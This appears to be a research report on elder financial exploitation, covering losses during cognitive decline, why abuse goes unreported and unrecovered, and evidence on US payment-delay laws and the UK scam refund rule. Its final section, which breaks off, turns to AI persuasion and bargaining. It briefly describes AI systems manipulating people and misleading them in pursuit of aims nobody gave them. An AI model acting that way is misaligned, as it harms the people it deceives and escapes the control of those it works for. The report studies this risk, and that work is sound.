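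In a 2017 paper, DeLiema and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of fraud by comparing how the wealth of victims and other people changed between 2010 and 2014. Victims of investment fraud lost about $32,000 more in non-housing wealth than other people, but the margin of error was about $220,000 in either direction, so the data were consistent with a very large average loss or none. Some of the frauds may also have happened after 2014, because people reported frauds from the five years before 2016.

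Nobody seems to have measured how much of the wealth that people lose during cognitive decline goes to thieves. Some losses come from mistakes, such as selling shares in a panic or forgetting an insurance premium, that owners would make even if everyone around them were honest. So the wealth studies are good evidence that declining owners find it harder to keep their money, but much weaker evidence that more capable people take it from them.

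### Ability, decline, awareness and the gap

Weaker cognition could cause losses in several ways. One is that a low level of ability is enough by itself, whatever the person's ability was before. If so, people who have always struggled with paperwork should lose money throughout their lives, not only in old age. Most of the studies measured level of ability and found only weak links with scams, except that people with dementia behaved differently once they were on the phone.

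Declining from a higher level of ability might do more harm than always having had a lower one, because the person arranged her finances when her ability was higher. A retired accountant whose ability falls from excellent to average may still run six accounts and a share portfolio, while someone who has always been average may have one savings account and a habit of asking his sister before he signs anything. The losses among former stock-market investors fit this explanation, and the credit records also point to decline. But those studies measured wealth and late payments, and none shows that decline leads to theft.

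Mazzonna and Peracchi's results suggest that being unaware of cognitive decline could make the losses worse. In a related 2017 test, DeLiema and colleagues found that people who rated their financial knowledge high relative to their test scores were no more likely than others to report fraud. However, people can be overconfident without having declined, so overconfidence is only a rough proxy for failing to notice a decline.

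People who notice their own cognitive decline may still be at risk. *Practical judgment in aging*, a study of 93 older adults, asked informants such as relatives and friends to rate how vulnerable each participant was to financial exploitation. The informants rated people who felt that their thinking had declined but still tested normally as more vulnerable than people with no such concerns. They may have been reacting to the complaints themselves, so this is weak evidence about real losses.

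The gap between the owner's ability and the other person's could also matter. If it does, a weak owner could be safe among people no sharper than she is, and even a clever owner would be at risk from a cleverer thief. None of these studies measured the gap. The Rush experiment used the same approach on everyone, and the phishing experiment sent everyone the same kind of emails, so the results show only how the targets differed. The panels and surveys contain no information about the thief's ability.

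Researchers could test whether the gap in ability between caller and target matters by randomly splitting a group between novice and expert callers who tell the same story. If the experts did much better, especially against the weakest targets, that would be evidence that relative ability matters. Beach, Czaja and colleagues (2019) designed a study of 720 older adults that measures exposure to scams separately from vulnerability to them, which would remove one source of confusion. But its measures also describe only the older person.

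The Rush experiment suggests one limit on how much the gap can matter. Of the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 97 were suspicious and gave nothing away. They could do this without being cleverer than the agent or working out what the scheme was. A woman who never gives out personal details on the phone can follow that rule even when the caller has a good answer to every question she asks. That may be why, once the researchers left out people with dementia, awareness of scams still separated the groups but general cognition no longer did. But refusing is much harder when the request comes from a son who does her shopping, or from an adviser whose help she needs.

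## Why is the abuse seldom noticed, and the money seldom recovered?

Most older people who lose money to abuse probably never get it back, mainly because few cases reach anyone who could recover it. In New York State, agencies knew of about one in 44 cases of financial exploitation. Victims recovered something in around 5% of the cases that reached Adult Protective Services there.

*Recovering from Elder Financial Exploitation* (CFPB, 2022) divides the path to repayment into four stages: recognising the exploitation, reporting it, investigating it and returning the money. A case can skip a stage, as when a nephew repays his aunt before anyone calls the police, but most cases that stall at one stage go no further. The CFPB interviewed 31 older people and carers who had experienced exploitation, and 12 professionals who deal with it. The interviews help explain why cases fail, but the group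 is too small and unrepresentative to show how often they do.

### The owner does not notice

Owners notice unfamiliar charges on a card statement more easily than missing cash, and large thefts more easily than small ones. One man told the CFPB that he overlooked his nephew's use of his debit card until the purchases got bigger.

Wealth can delay discovery too. Another victim's son took tens of thousands of dollars from her savings over about a year, and she didn't notice because the loss made no difference to her daily life. By contrast, a man expecting a cheque for about $200 rang his bank when it didn't arrive, and learned that someone had forged his signature and cashed it.

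Investment returns can also hide a steady theft. Suppose a son takes $300 a week from a mother who has $500,000 invested at 4% a year. He takes $15,600 in a year, while her investments earn about $20,000. If she spends little of the return herself, her balance will still rise over the year.

A relative who steals is often the person who would normally catch the theft. He may open his mother's post, receive the bank's security alerts on his phone and explain the withdrawals to her accountant. An agent under a power of attorney may be able to redirect her statements to his own address. The theft may also look like ordinary spending, since a son who does his mother's shopping would already be using her card at the supermarket.

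Discovery then depends on someone else looking at the accounts. In one family, a son withdrew money from his widowed mother's account for months while her memory was failing. His sister found out only when she became more involved in their mother's care. One professional said her organisation sometimes finds children misusing a power of attorney while reviewing clients' papers for another reason.

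Surveys cannot count thefts that the victim has not noticed. The nearest measurement concerns fraud by strangers. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people of all ages it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being deceived. The FBI runs this operation to warn people while they can still stop paying, so the share of all such victims who are unaware of the fraud is probably lower.

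### The owner does not see it as abuse

An owner may know where the money went and still not think of the loss as exploitation. One woman the CFPB interviewed let her daughter, the daughter's fiancé and their child move in, on the understanding that they would pay rent and share the bills. They stopped paying after a few months. The mother described this as helping her daughter get back on her feet, until she could no longer afford to support everyone and had to apply for public assistance.

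Many parents would willingly house an unemployed daughter rent-free, though an outsider might call this arrangement exploitation from the month the rent stopped. The mother's view of it changed gradually, so there was no single day when she could have discovered a theft.

A romance or lottery scam can also be hard to recognise because the victim expects the relationship or the prize to become real if she keeps paying. Admitting the fraud means giving up that hope as well as the money. One carer said that her mother-in-law believed more firmly in an online romance as her cognition declined. When her adult children urged her to report it, she stopped speaking to them, so they could no longer watch over her.

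Owners who don't realize their cognition is declining have even less reason to question a transaction, and those who live alone may have nobody to question it for them.

### The owner tells nobody

Victims who recognise the abuse often keep it to themselves out of shame. A man who had invested in a fake business told the CFPB that he had not gone to the police because the decision to invest had been his own.

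Some victims depend on the perpetrator. If the daughter who steals from her father also drives him to dialysis, reporting her could leave him without transport and perhaps without a home. The dependence can also be purely emotional. One woman went back to a romance scammer, despite a social worker's advice, because she missed his voice on the phone.

Parents also protect their children. Professionals told the CFPB that exploitation in families often begins when an older person tries to help a relative who has lost a job or has a gambling or drug problem. Reporting the relative would make those troubles worse. Victims can also pity perpetrators who are not relatives. One victim who lost $2,500 to an acquaintance did not report her because the acquaintance had children.

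People in the early stages of cognitive decline may also stay silent because they fear that reporting the abuse will lead others to question whether they can still manage alone. An 82-year-old who tells her family that she sent $9,000 to a stranger might lose control of the rest of her savings.

Not reporting the abuse can also be a reasonable choice. Suppose a father has lost $5,000 to his daughter and has a one-in-20 chance of getting it all back if he reports her. On average he would recover $250, but he would have to go through police interviews and paperwork, and he might lose his relationship with her.

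Victims of strangers have less to lose by reporting than victims of people they trust, and some told the CFPB that they wanted to see the culprit punished or to protect other people. In the 2017 crime survey described earlier, nearly half of older fraud victims with larger losses told the police. A far smaller share of exploitation by trusted people reaches an agency in New York.

### The New York comparison

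The New York figure comes from *Under the Radar* (2011), by Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and the New York City Department for the Aging. Mark Lachs and Jacquelin Berman led the study, which compared older people's reports of abuse with agency records.

The self-reports came from the New York State survey described earlier, which asked about abuse in the past year. Separately, the researchers asked agencies across the state, including Adult Protective Services, police forces, prosecutors and domestic violence programmes, how many victims they had served in 2008. Using data from the 292 agencies that supplied it, and adjusting for people who had gone to more than one agency, they counted 11,432 victims of all kinds of elder abuse.

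| Type of abuse | Survey, per 1,000 older people | Agency records, per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 42.1 | 0.96 | 43.9 |
| Neglect | 18.3 | 0.32 | 57.2 |
| Physical (survey figure includes sexual abuse) | 22.4 | 1.13 | 19.8 |
| Emotional | 16.4 | 1.37 | 12.0 |
| Any | 76.0 | 3.24 | 23.5 |

Financial exploitation was the most common type of abuse in the survey, but agencies recorded emotional and physical abuse more often. One reason may be that a neighbour can hear shouting or see a bruise but has no way to see the victim's bank balance.

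The ratio of 44 is imprecise. Some agencies could not supply full data on their cases, which makes the ratio too high, though the largest programmes did provide comprehensive figures. The researchers could not tell how much of the gap came from poor record-keeping. The survey rate is also uncertain. Peterson and colleagues' later analysis of the same survey gave the lower rate of 2.7% cited earlier, which would reduce the ratio to about 28.

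Other features of the design make the ratio too low. The survey asked only about abuse by trusted people, while the Adult Protective Services records also included abuse by others. The people surveyed were all cognitively intact, according to *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Elder Abuse and Neglect* (2015), but agencies also serve people with dementia, so their records include some victims the survey could not have found.

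Other studies have found much smaller gaps. *Under the Radar* cites a 2009 MetLife study, which estimated that one in five cases of financial exploitation comes to light, and a 1998 national study, which found about five unreported incidents of abuse, neglect or self-neglect for every reported one. The true ratio for financial exploitation could therefore be well below 44, but in all of these studies most cases stay hidden from the authorities.

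A case missing from agency records may still be known to other people. If a victim told only her sister, her bank or her lawyer, her case would count as unreported.

### What banks pass on

A bank may suspect abuse before the owner does. It can file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury, but the report does not send anyone to check on the owner. To get someone to visit, the bank usually has to contact the police or Adult Protective Services as well.

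According to American Banker's *CFPB urges financial institutions to report elder fraud cases*, the CFPB's 2019 study found that only 28% of financial institutions' suspicious activity reports on elder financial abuse mentioned telling a local, state or federal authority. Among money services businesses, the share was 1%.

Banks and credit unions must therefore have alerted an authority in considerably more than 28% of the cases they reported. If transfer firms filed half of the reports, the other institutions would have needed a rate of about 55% to bring the average to 28%. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because an employee could have phoned the police without mentioning it in the report.

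Financial institutions report only a small fraction of incidents. They filed about 63,500 reports on elder financial exploitation in 2017, when there were an estimated 3.5 million incidents, according to the CFPB's *Financial institutions report widespread elder financial abuse*. That is about one report for every 55 incidents. If institutions told another authority about 28% of the cases they reported, they directly referred roughly one incident in 200.

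Many institutions hesitate to report suspected abuse because they worry about customers' privacy, as the CFPB noted in updated advice to banks and credit unions. Professionals interviewed for the 2022 study said that staff also fear lawsuits, especially when the customer made the payment willingly, and that some employees do not know what they have to report.

A call to the family can work faster than an official report. One bank telephoned a customer's son because she had asked for an $18,000 money order and would not say who it was for. But the nearest relative is sometimes the thief, so a bank that made such calls routinely would alert some thieves.

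### The authorities do not take it up

Victims who do report may find that nobody accepts the case. One man told the CFPB that his credit union, the local police and the district attorney's office had kept referring him to one another. Police often regard theft within a family as a private dispute. When another man reported a partner who had exploited him, the police said they could do little because the two lived together.

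Some officers also decline scam cases because the victim sent the money voluntarily, or because they expect never to find the culprit. The CFPB suggests that this pessimism reinforces itself. Fewer victims report if they expect no help from the police, and the police put less effort into investigating if they expect to recover nothing, so both see few successful cases.

Adult Protective Services may also close a case because the victim refuses help, which it generally cannot force on an adult who has mental capacity. If a mother tells the investigator that she wanted her son to have the money, the agency may have little choice but to leave. This respects her wishes if she means it, but she may have said it because she is afraid of her son, and then she is left alone with him.

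The CFPB does not report how often agencies close cases or prosecutors bring charges. It called for more research using agency records, although earlier researchers had found that some states' records had incomplete data on recovered money.

Federal cases are better documented. In the year to June 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) pursued 283 criminal and civil cases over conduct that targeted or disproportionately affected older people. The cases involved 608 defendants, more than a million victims and about $2.4 billion in actual or alleged thefts. More than a third concerned schemes based abroad.

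These figures do not give a prosecution rate, because a single case can cover years of fraud against thousands of people. The cases average about 3,700 victims and $8.4 million in losses, or roughly $2,300 per victim. Federal prosecutors evidently concentrate on large schemes, so local police and prosecutors usually handle cases like that of a son who takes $15,600 from his mother.

### Why the victim is a poor witness

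If a stranger uses a stolen card, bank records may prove most of the case without the victim's help. But when a son spends his mother's money, the records show the spending but not whether she agreed to it, and often only the two of them know.

A victim's memory loss makes her testimony easy to attack. She may be unable to say when she signed a cheque or what her son told her it was for. One professional told the CFPB that many victims are too impaired by dementia to take part in an investigation or prosecution.

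If the mother instead remembers clearly, gives a precise account and seems fully capable, the son's lawyer can argue that she was just as capable of making a gift. To win, a prosecutor may have to show that she was reliable enough to describe what happened but vulnerable enough for her son to exploit. Both can be true, especially if he used threats or lies, but this is harder to explain to a jury than a burglary.

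Some victims also hold back evidence. They may be too embarrassed to show investigators the messages they sent to a romance scammer, and some tell the scammer what the detectives know. Others are exhausted. One man with health problems told the CFPB he would rather lose the money than go through an investigation.

Good financial records can make up for a weak witness. A forensic accountant interviewed by the CFPB said that investigators need cancelled cheques and copies of withdrawal and deposit slips to build a case. Relatives can also help reconstruct what happened. But a perpetrator who has been handling the owner's paperwork may hold these records himself.

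### Proving that consent was not real

Many of the transfers described earlier carry the owner's genuine signature, so anyone who challenges them has to explain why it should not count. If they argue that she lacked mental capacity, they have to argue that she lacked it on the day she signed.

Suppose a woman signs her house over to a carer in 2022, and her family finds out in 2025. A doctor then diagnoses moderate dementia. The diagnosis makes it more likely that she was already impaired in 2022, but people decline at different speeds, and many have good and bad days. Unless someone tested her close to the date of the deed, the court may have to rely on old medical notes and on what neighbours and relatives remember. The defence in the Bettencourt trial relied on a similar gap in the medical evidence.

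A family can claim undue influence without proving that the owner lacked capacity, and a legal presumption can sometimes shift the burden of proof to the recipient. But the family still needs evidence about a relationship that developed mostly in private. They may have visited twice a year, while the carer was there throughout and can describe the relationship in detail.

### How often victims recover anything

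According to the CFPB, experts generally agree that few victims recover any of their money, but nobody has done a comprehensive study of how often victims do. The 5% figure comes from a 2016 study of case files from Adult Protective Services in New York. It includes partial recoveries, so a victim who got back $200 of $20,000 would count as having recovered money.

On the New York figures, if agencies learn of one case in 44 and 5% of those lead to some recovery, roughly one victim in 880 gets money back after going to an agency. If agencies learn of one case in 28, it is one in 560. The overall chance of recovery is better than this, because victims can also get money back from a card company or directly from the perpetrator without any agency knowing.

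### Fast recalls

Money is easiest to recover while it is still in an account that a bank can freeze. A victim who has just wired her savings to a fraudster can file a complaint with the FBI and ask her bank to recall the payment. If the case qualifies, an FBI team contacts the bank that received the money and asks it to hold whatever is left. The team may also follow the money to the next account.

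In 2025 the FBI started 3,900 of these recalls, involving about $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. For victims aged 60 and over, there were 642 recalls involving $65.4 million, and banks froze $32.9 million, or 50%.

Very few older victims benefit from this. The FBI started one recall for every 313 complaints from people aged 60 and over, and the frozen money came to about 0.4% of the losses they reported. Frozen money still has to get back to its owner, and several victims may have claims on the same account.

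Older people accounted for 37% of all losses reported to the FBI, but only about 6% of the money in its recalls. The difference probably reflects the type of fraud and how soon victims discover it. Most recalls in earlier years involved business email compromise, in which a company may discover within days that it has paid the wrong account. A retiree who believes in a fake trading platform may keep paying for months, often in cryptocurrency, and a recall is probably useless by the time she asks for help.

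Stolen money can move fast. In a March 2025 case, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email, apparently from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. But fraudsters had told the account's owner, himself the victim of another scam, to send $1 million on to Hong Kong, so the FBI also had to start an international recall.

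Card payments are relatively easy to reverse if the owner did not authorise them. One woman in the CFPB's interviews got back about $8,000 stolen from her bank account within a few days of reporting it. Another victim, whose stolen identity had been used to open several credit cards, spent about three months writing letters and sending forms. Owners who made the payment themselves have a weaker claim, unless the law requires the bank to refund people who were tricked into paying. Professionals consider money sent by gift card or wire transfer almost impossible to recover once the recipient has collected it.

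### Slow civil claims

An owner who misses the chance to reverse a transfer quickly may have to sue. She is most likely to recover real estate, because a house is hard to hide. If a mother has signed her home over to her son and he still owns it, a court can cancel the deed and restore her title. If he has sold it to a buyer who knew nothing about the abuse, she may have to pursue him for the money instead.

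Legal costs rule out many smaller claims. One man told the CFPB that he gave up on recovering about $2,500 when he learned what a lawyer would cost. Even a much larger claim may not be worth pursuing. Suppose a woman has lost $25,000, a lawsuit would cost her $15,000, and she has a 50% chance of winning and, if she wins, a 50% chance of collecting. Her expected recovery is $6,250, less than half the cost.

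A victim who wins in court still has to collect the money. One woman had to hire a collection agency to enforce a judgment, and it succeeded only because the perpetrator received an inheritance. Wealthier victims can afford to keep pursuing a judgment, so although they may be slower to notice a theft, they may be more likely to recover the money once they do.

Besides paying a lawyer, a mother who sues her child may lose her carer or her contact with her grandchildren, and the rest of the family may take sides. Professionals told the CFPB that a letter from a lawyer or counselling from a social worker sometimes persuades a relative to repay quietly, particularly if it lets him save face.

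Many owners die before a case ends. The estate can often continue the claim, but the executor decides whether to, and the executor may be the son who took the money. His sister could ask a court to replace him, but she would have to pay for that herself and prove her mother's wishes without her mother's testimony.

### Restitution that arrives too late

A criminal court can order a convicted thief to repay the victim, but the thief may be unable to pay. Professionals told the CFPB that perpetrators usually spend the money quickly, often on gambling or drugs. One man decided not to pursue his nephew over thousands of dollars in card charges because the nephew had already spent all the money on drugs.

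Repayment then depends on what the perpetrator earns, which may be almost nothing while he is in prison. One professional had never seen a restitution order for more than $100 a month. At that rate, it would take more than 19 years to repay $23,200, the median loss to someone the victim knew in the CFPB's sample of bank reports. An 80-year-old victim would be 99 at the last payment. Repaying the average loss to a fiduciary, $83,600, would take about 70 years.

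Even those small payments often stop. Professionals said that courts seldom act on missed payments unless the victim complains, so she has to keep track of them for years. This evidence comes from interviews, and the CFPB gives no figures on how much of the restitution ordered is paid.

One prosecutor said that the best chance of repayment comes during plea negotiations, when the defendant can get a shorter sentence by repaying at once. Defendants facing prison sometimes hand over money that they would not pay under a later court order. But they can do this only if they still have the money or can borrow it, and the lenders may be the same relatives they stole from.

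Victims recover more when a solvent company shares the blame. In 2017 the money transfer firm Western Union agreed to pay $586 million to compensate people defrauded through its services. But victims have to claim their share of a settlement, and one professional said some throw the forms away because they suspect another scam. One woman who had recovered nothing received an email, apparently from her state attorney general's office, saying she might be owed restitution. She did not reply because she thought it might have come from the people who had robbed her.

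## Which protections have been shown to reduce losses?

The best evidence is for US state laws that let financial professionals delay suspicious payments and for a UK rule that makes payment firms refund most scam victims. The US laws seem to have cut police-recorded financial crime against older people by about 4% in their first year and 7% in their second. The UK rule has improved victims' chances of a refund, but whether it has reduced fraud is less clear.

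### Laws that let advisers delay a payment

In 2016, the association of US state securities regulators approved a model law for states to copy. It let investment advisers and brokers discuss suspected financial abuse of an older client with a trusted contact the client had named, such as a daughter, which privacy laws had previously made difficult. It also let them delay a withdrawal from the client's account for up to 15 to 25 days while they investigated. The law did not require anyone to use these new powers, and it set no penalty for letting a suspicious payment through.

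By the end of 2020, 30 states had similar laws, which took effect at different times. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) used the differences in timing to estimate the laws' effects. The paper took the monthly number of reports of elder financial exploitation that institutions filed with the Treasury in each of 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020, and compared how the numbers changed in states with and without a law. If reports rose by 10 in a state after its law took effect, and by 15 over the same months in a similar state without one, the estimated effect of the law would be five fewer reports.

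The laws reduced reports by about 14% of the average, or roughly one report every five months in a typical county. Reports fell by 9% after one year and 23% after two. Few states had had laws in place for much longer than two years, so the later estimates are imprecise and the study cannot show how long the effect lasts.

The comparison is fair only if reports would have followed the same trend in both groups of states without the laws. They did so before the laws, and a state's earlier abuse rate, income and elderly population did not predict when it would adopt one.

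Fewer reports could also mean that advisers were clearing up false alarms with a phone call. To check this, Carlin and colleagues looked at police records of financial crimes in which the victim had lost money. They compared victims aged 65 and over with those aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Crimes against the older group fell by 3.9% after one year and 7.2% after two, relative to the younger group. The fall was larger for losses above about $700. These percentages are smaller than in the Treasury reports, plausibly because police also record many crimes against people who are not advisers' clients.

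Other details suggest that the advisers were responsible for the fall. It was larger in counties with more investment advisers per person, and counties with no advisers or brokers saw no effect. Reports from money transfer firms, which rarely employ either, did not fall. Older people in places with weaker social ties benefited most, perhaps because they had fewer friends and relatives to notice a problem.

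The laws introduced both powers together, so the study cannot separate the effect of trusted contacts from that of delays. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that advisers handled nine out of ten cases by calling the trusted contact and used delays as a last resort. Some of the benefit may also come from deterrence. Bole (2025) notes that professionals told relatives about the new laws. A nephew who knows that his aunt's adviser may call her daughter has a reason not to take her money.

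The size of the effect is still uncertain. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), an earlier version of the study, puts the fall in suspected cases at 4% to 6%, while Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* puts it at 15%. These estimates count cases, so they do not show how much money the laws saved.

About half of US states also let banks hold suspicious payments. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (2025), more than half of bankers in those states have used this power. That shows banks find the power useful, but not that it reduces losses.

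### Staff training, joint teams and education

In the UK, the Banking Protocol scheme trains branch staff to recognise customers who may be about to pay a criminal, and to call the police while the customer is still in the branch. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, credits the scheme with stopping £58.8 million from being stolen in 2025. Staff made 12,034 emergency calls that year, so the average is about £4,900 per call.

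In one case, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work and came back to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men in the van.

The scheme clearly helped those customers, but the yearly total is weak evidence that the training works. It is the industry's own figure, with no comparison between trained and untrained branches. Some staff would have called the police without the training, and some customers may have paid the same criminal from home a week later.

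UK Finance says a police unit that the finance industry funds and helped to set up prevented £273 million of losses in 2025, compared with £64.9 million in 2024. Such a big jump in one year suggests that the total depends heavily on a few large cases or on how the unit values a fraud that did not happen. The unit pursues organised fraud against people of all ages, so its results are weak evidence about teams in which social workers, doctors and police jointly handle an older person's case.

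The evidence on public education is weaker still. UK Finance says that losses from impersonation scams fell to a record low in 2025, and it partly credits customer education. But banks were strengthening their own controls over the same period, which could explain the fall even if customers' behaviour did not change. In the simulated scam in Chicago, the people who cooperated with the fake agent had the lowest scam awareness. This suggests that education might help, but the researchers did not test whether teaching people about scams would have protected them.

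### The UK refund rule

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, someone deceives a customer into making a payment herself. Until October 2024, UK refunds for these scams depended largely on a voluntary code. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK regulator, found that firms that had signed the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Other firms, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

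Since 7 October 2024, the victim's payment firm has had to refund her, usually within five business days, and the firm that received the money must cover half the refund. Receiving firms had generally paid nothing before, so the rule gave them a new reason to look for criminals among their customers.

The rule lets a firm deduct up to £100 and caps the mandatory refund at £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The rule excludes card payments, international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. A firm can also refuse a refund if the customer did not take enough care, for instance by ignoring its warnings.

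Vulnerable customers have more protection. If a customer's vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself from the scam, the firm cannot charge the £100 or refuse to pay because she was careless. A woman with early dementia who clicked past a warning she could not understand should get her money back, up to the limit. Being 80 would presumably not be enough by itself, because the test depends on personal circumstances.

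The £85,000 refund limit affects fewer than 1% of eligible claims, but those losses can be ruinous. A retiree who loses £300,000 in a single eligible scam could still be £215,000 poorer after the refund. The rule also does little to protect people from pressure by relatives. If a son bullies his mother into giving him £10,000, the payment would probably not count as a scam, because the money goes to the person she meant to pay, for the purpose she had agreed to.

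The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that between October 2024 and March 2026, firms refunded 88% of the money lost in claims that the rule covers. They refunded £249.6 million in the last 12 months of that period. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. The regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, gives a refund rate of 97%. The 88% figure may be lower partly because its total includes some money that firms do not have to refund, such as losses above the limit.

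The rule does not cover many victims. When Frontier Economics included scams outside the rule, it found that the share of losses refunded had risen only from 54% to 65%. The share ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, although differences in record-keeping explain part of that gap.

Even so, these victims do far better than most people without such a rule. But their payment firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims, so the industry bears most of the loss and the criminals keep most of what they stole.

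### Has the rule reduced fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams sent through Faster Payments, the UK's main instant payment system, was £73 million (21%) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics points out that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which the new costs gave the strongest incentive to reduce it. But firms with unusually high fraud one year tend to have less the next under any rules. Interviews with firms provide better support. One firm that had never signed the voluntary code said that the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and that the rule was the main reason for its new investment.

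The industry's own figures, however, show APP fraud rising. UK Finance counted a record 248,070 cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, according to Mondaq's *APP Fraud*. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22% from a year earlier, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | Faster Payments scams, by date of payment | Value 21% lower in the first year than in 2023 |
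| Payment Systems Regulator | Eligible claims, by date closed | About 58,400 in early 2026, up 5% on the previous quarter but 6% below mid-2025 |
| LBC, from UK Finance figures | All APP scams, by date closed | Losses up 22% and cases up 25% in the first half of 2026 |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Frontier Economics dated scams by payment and counted only those reported within six months. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the investment scams in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably began before the rule. UK Finance (2026) objects that using payment dates gives an incomplete picture because it misses scams that victims have not yet discovered. UK Finance's figures also cover more kinds of account and payment than Frontier's.

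But timing cannot explain all of the recent rise. The Paypers' *UK Finance* reports that losses from purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that do not exist, rose 24% in the first half of 2026. Buyers usually notice within weeks that their goods haven't arrived. The fall in the rule's first year may well have been real but may not have lasted.

Some criminals also seem to have switched to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses from international APP scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025, but Frontier Economics could not tell how much of this rise the rule had caused. None of these figures is broken down by age, so the effect on older people could be larger or smaller than the overall effect.

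### What protection costs

Frontier Economics estimates that the UK rule costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud prevention and administration. If the whole £73 million fall in fraud is due to the rule, the benefit exceeds this cost. But if the rule also caused the entire rise in international scams, and fraud not yet reported fell by the same proportion as reported fraud, the net effect ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million a year.

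Stopping more scams also has drawbacks for customers, because banks will stop more legitimate payments too. Out of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments after the rule took effect, about £116 went to scams. If a bank's system caught 80% of the scam money and wrongly stopped just 0.1% of the rest, it would stop about £93 of fraud and £1,000 of legitimate payments for every £1 million sent, or nearly £11 of legitimate payments for each £1 of fraud.

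Most of those legitimate payments would go through after a check, but delays can still do harm. UK firms can now hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). A hold that long could make a house buyer miss the completion date, and US delays can last for weeks. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had made some payments harder, but found little evidence of serious wider harm. Carlin and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate withdrawals advisers delayed.

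Delays also limit an owner's freedom to use her own money. Suppose an 82-year-old wants to give her grandson $30,000 to start a café. Her adviser thinks the grandson is taking advantage of her, so he delays the payment and calls her daughter, who opposes the gift. Even if the adviser releases the money a week later, the daughter now knows about a decision her mother might have wanted to keep private. Letting the owner choose the trusted contact in advance reduces this problem, since she can pick someone discreet. The contact also gets no control over her money, unlike an agent under a power of attorney.

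Briefly delaying a transfer respects the owner's freedom more than refusing it does, but it also protects her less. A delay works best against a caller who needs the money within the hour, because it gives her time to talk to someone else or notice that his story makes no sense. It would probably do little against someone who has spent years winning her affection. Liliane Bettencourt, for example, might have confirmed her gifts to Banier when the delay ended.

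People given the power to protect an owner's money can also abuse it, as some guardians have. A power to delay payments is harder to abuse than a power to spend, because an adviser who can only pause a withdrawal cannot pay himself that way. He could still stop a dissatisfied client from moving her savings to a rival firm. The US laws partly guard against this by requiring the firm to investigate and send its findings to the state regulator and Adult Protective Services. Carlin and colleagues found no increase in regulatory action against advisers after the laws took effect, although regulators may not hear about every misuse.

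### What the effective measures require

Both measures depend on a third party who can see the payment before the money is out of reach. An adviser sees a client's request to withdraw $80,000, and a bank sees a transfer to an account opened last week, but neither would notice a carer keeping the change from the shopping.

The third party must also be able to tell whether a transaction is suspicious. The effect of the US laws was more closely linked to the number of investment advisers in a county than to the number of brokers. Carlin and colleagues suggest that this is because advisers know their clients better, while brokers often handle one-off trades. The two numbers are closely correlated, so this comparison is tentative. A receiving bank can see, for example, that a student's account has just received large payments from six strangers, even though it knows nothing about the victim.

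Recognizing a suspicious payment is of limited use without the power to stop it. US financial firms already had to report suspicious withdrawals to the Treasury before the model law, but reporting did little to limit losses because the money was often hard to recover by the time anyone investigated.

It also helps if the third party loses money when it fails to act. In Frontier Economics' interviews, the firms that had rarely paid refunds before the UK rule described the biggest changes to their fraud controls. Online platforms do not have to contribute to refunds, although UK Finance says that 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online. Banks would save money if platforms contributed, but their argument for it is consistent with how firms responded when they had to pay refunds themselves.

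A penalty does not seem essential, since the US laws had an effect without one. Advisers may have acted out of concern for their clients, or because they earn fees on the money that stays in the account. The effect was stronger where advisers had wealthier clients, which fits the second explanation, but it did not vary with how advisers charged.

Some of the largest transfers have no third party who meets all these conditions. When an owner signs her house over to her carer, the notary sees the deed and could refuse. But judging the gift is not normally his job, and he probably would not have to compensate her if it turned out to be abuse.

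## What happens when an AI does the persuading or the bargaining?

AI systems can persuade strangers in text chats better than expert humans, and stronger AI agents tend to get better prices than weaker ones. In the one experiment where researchers asked participants about this, most people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. But the experiments involve small sums, willing participants or simulated owners, so they are weak evidence of how much wealth people will lose.

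An AI could cost an owner money in three ways. A criminal might use it as a tool, for example to write messages for a romance scam. It might bargain lawfully on behalf of a rival owner, such as a buyer who wants a widow's house cheaply. Or it might mislead people to pursue an aim that nobody gave it.

The evidence on criminals' use of AI is the most extensive. It includes complaint data and several experiments on people, only one of which specifically recruited older people. The evidence on bargaining comes from simulations and one small market with real goods. These experiments show an AI acting for itself only in isolated incidents, because their designers chose the AI's goals.

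### What complaints can show

In 2025 the FBI received 3,143 complaints labelled as AI-related from people aged 60 and over, who reported losing $352 million. These complaints accounted for less than 2% of all complaints from that age group and about 4.5% of its reported losses.

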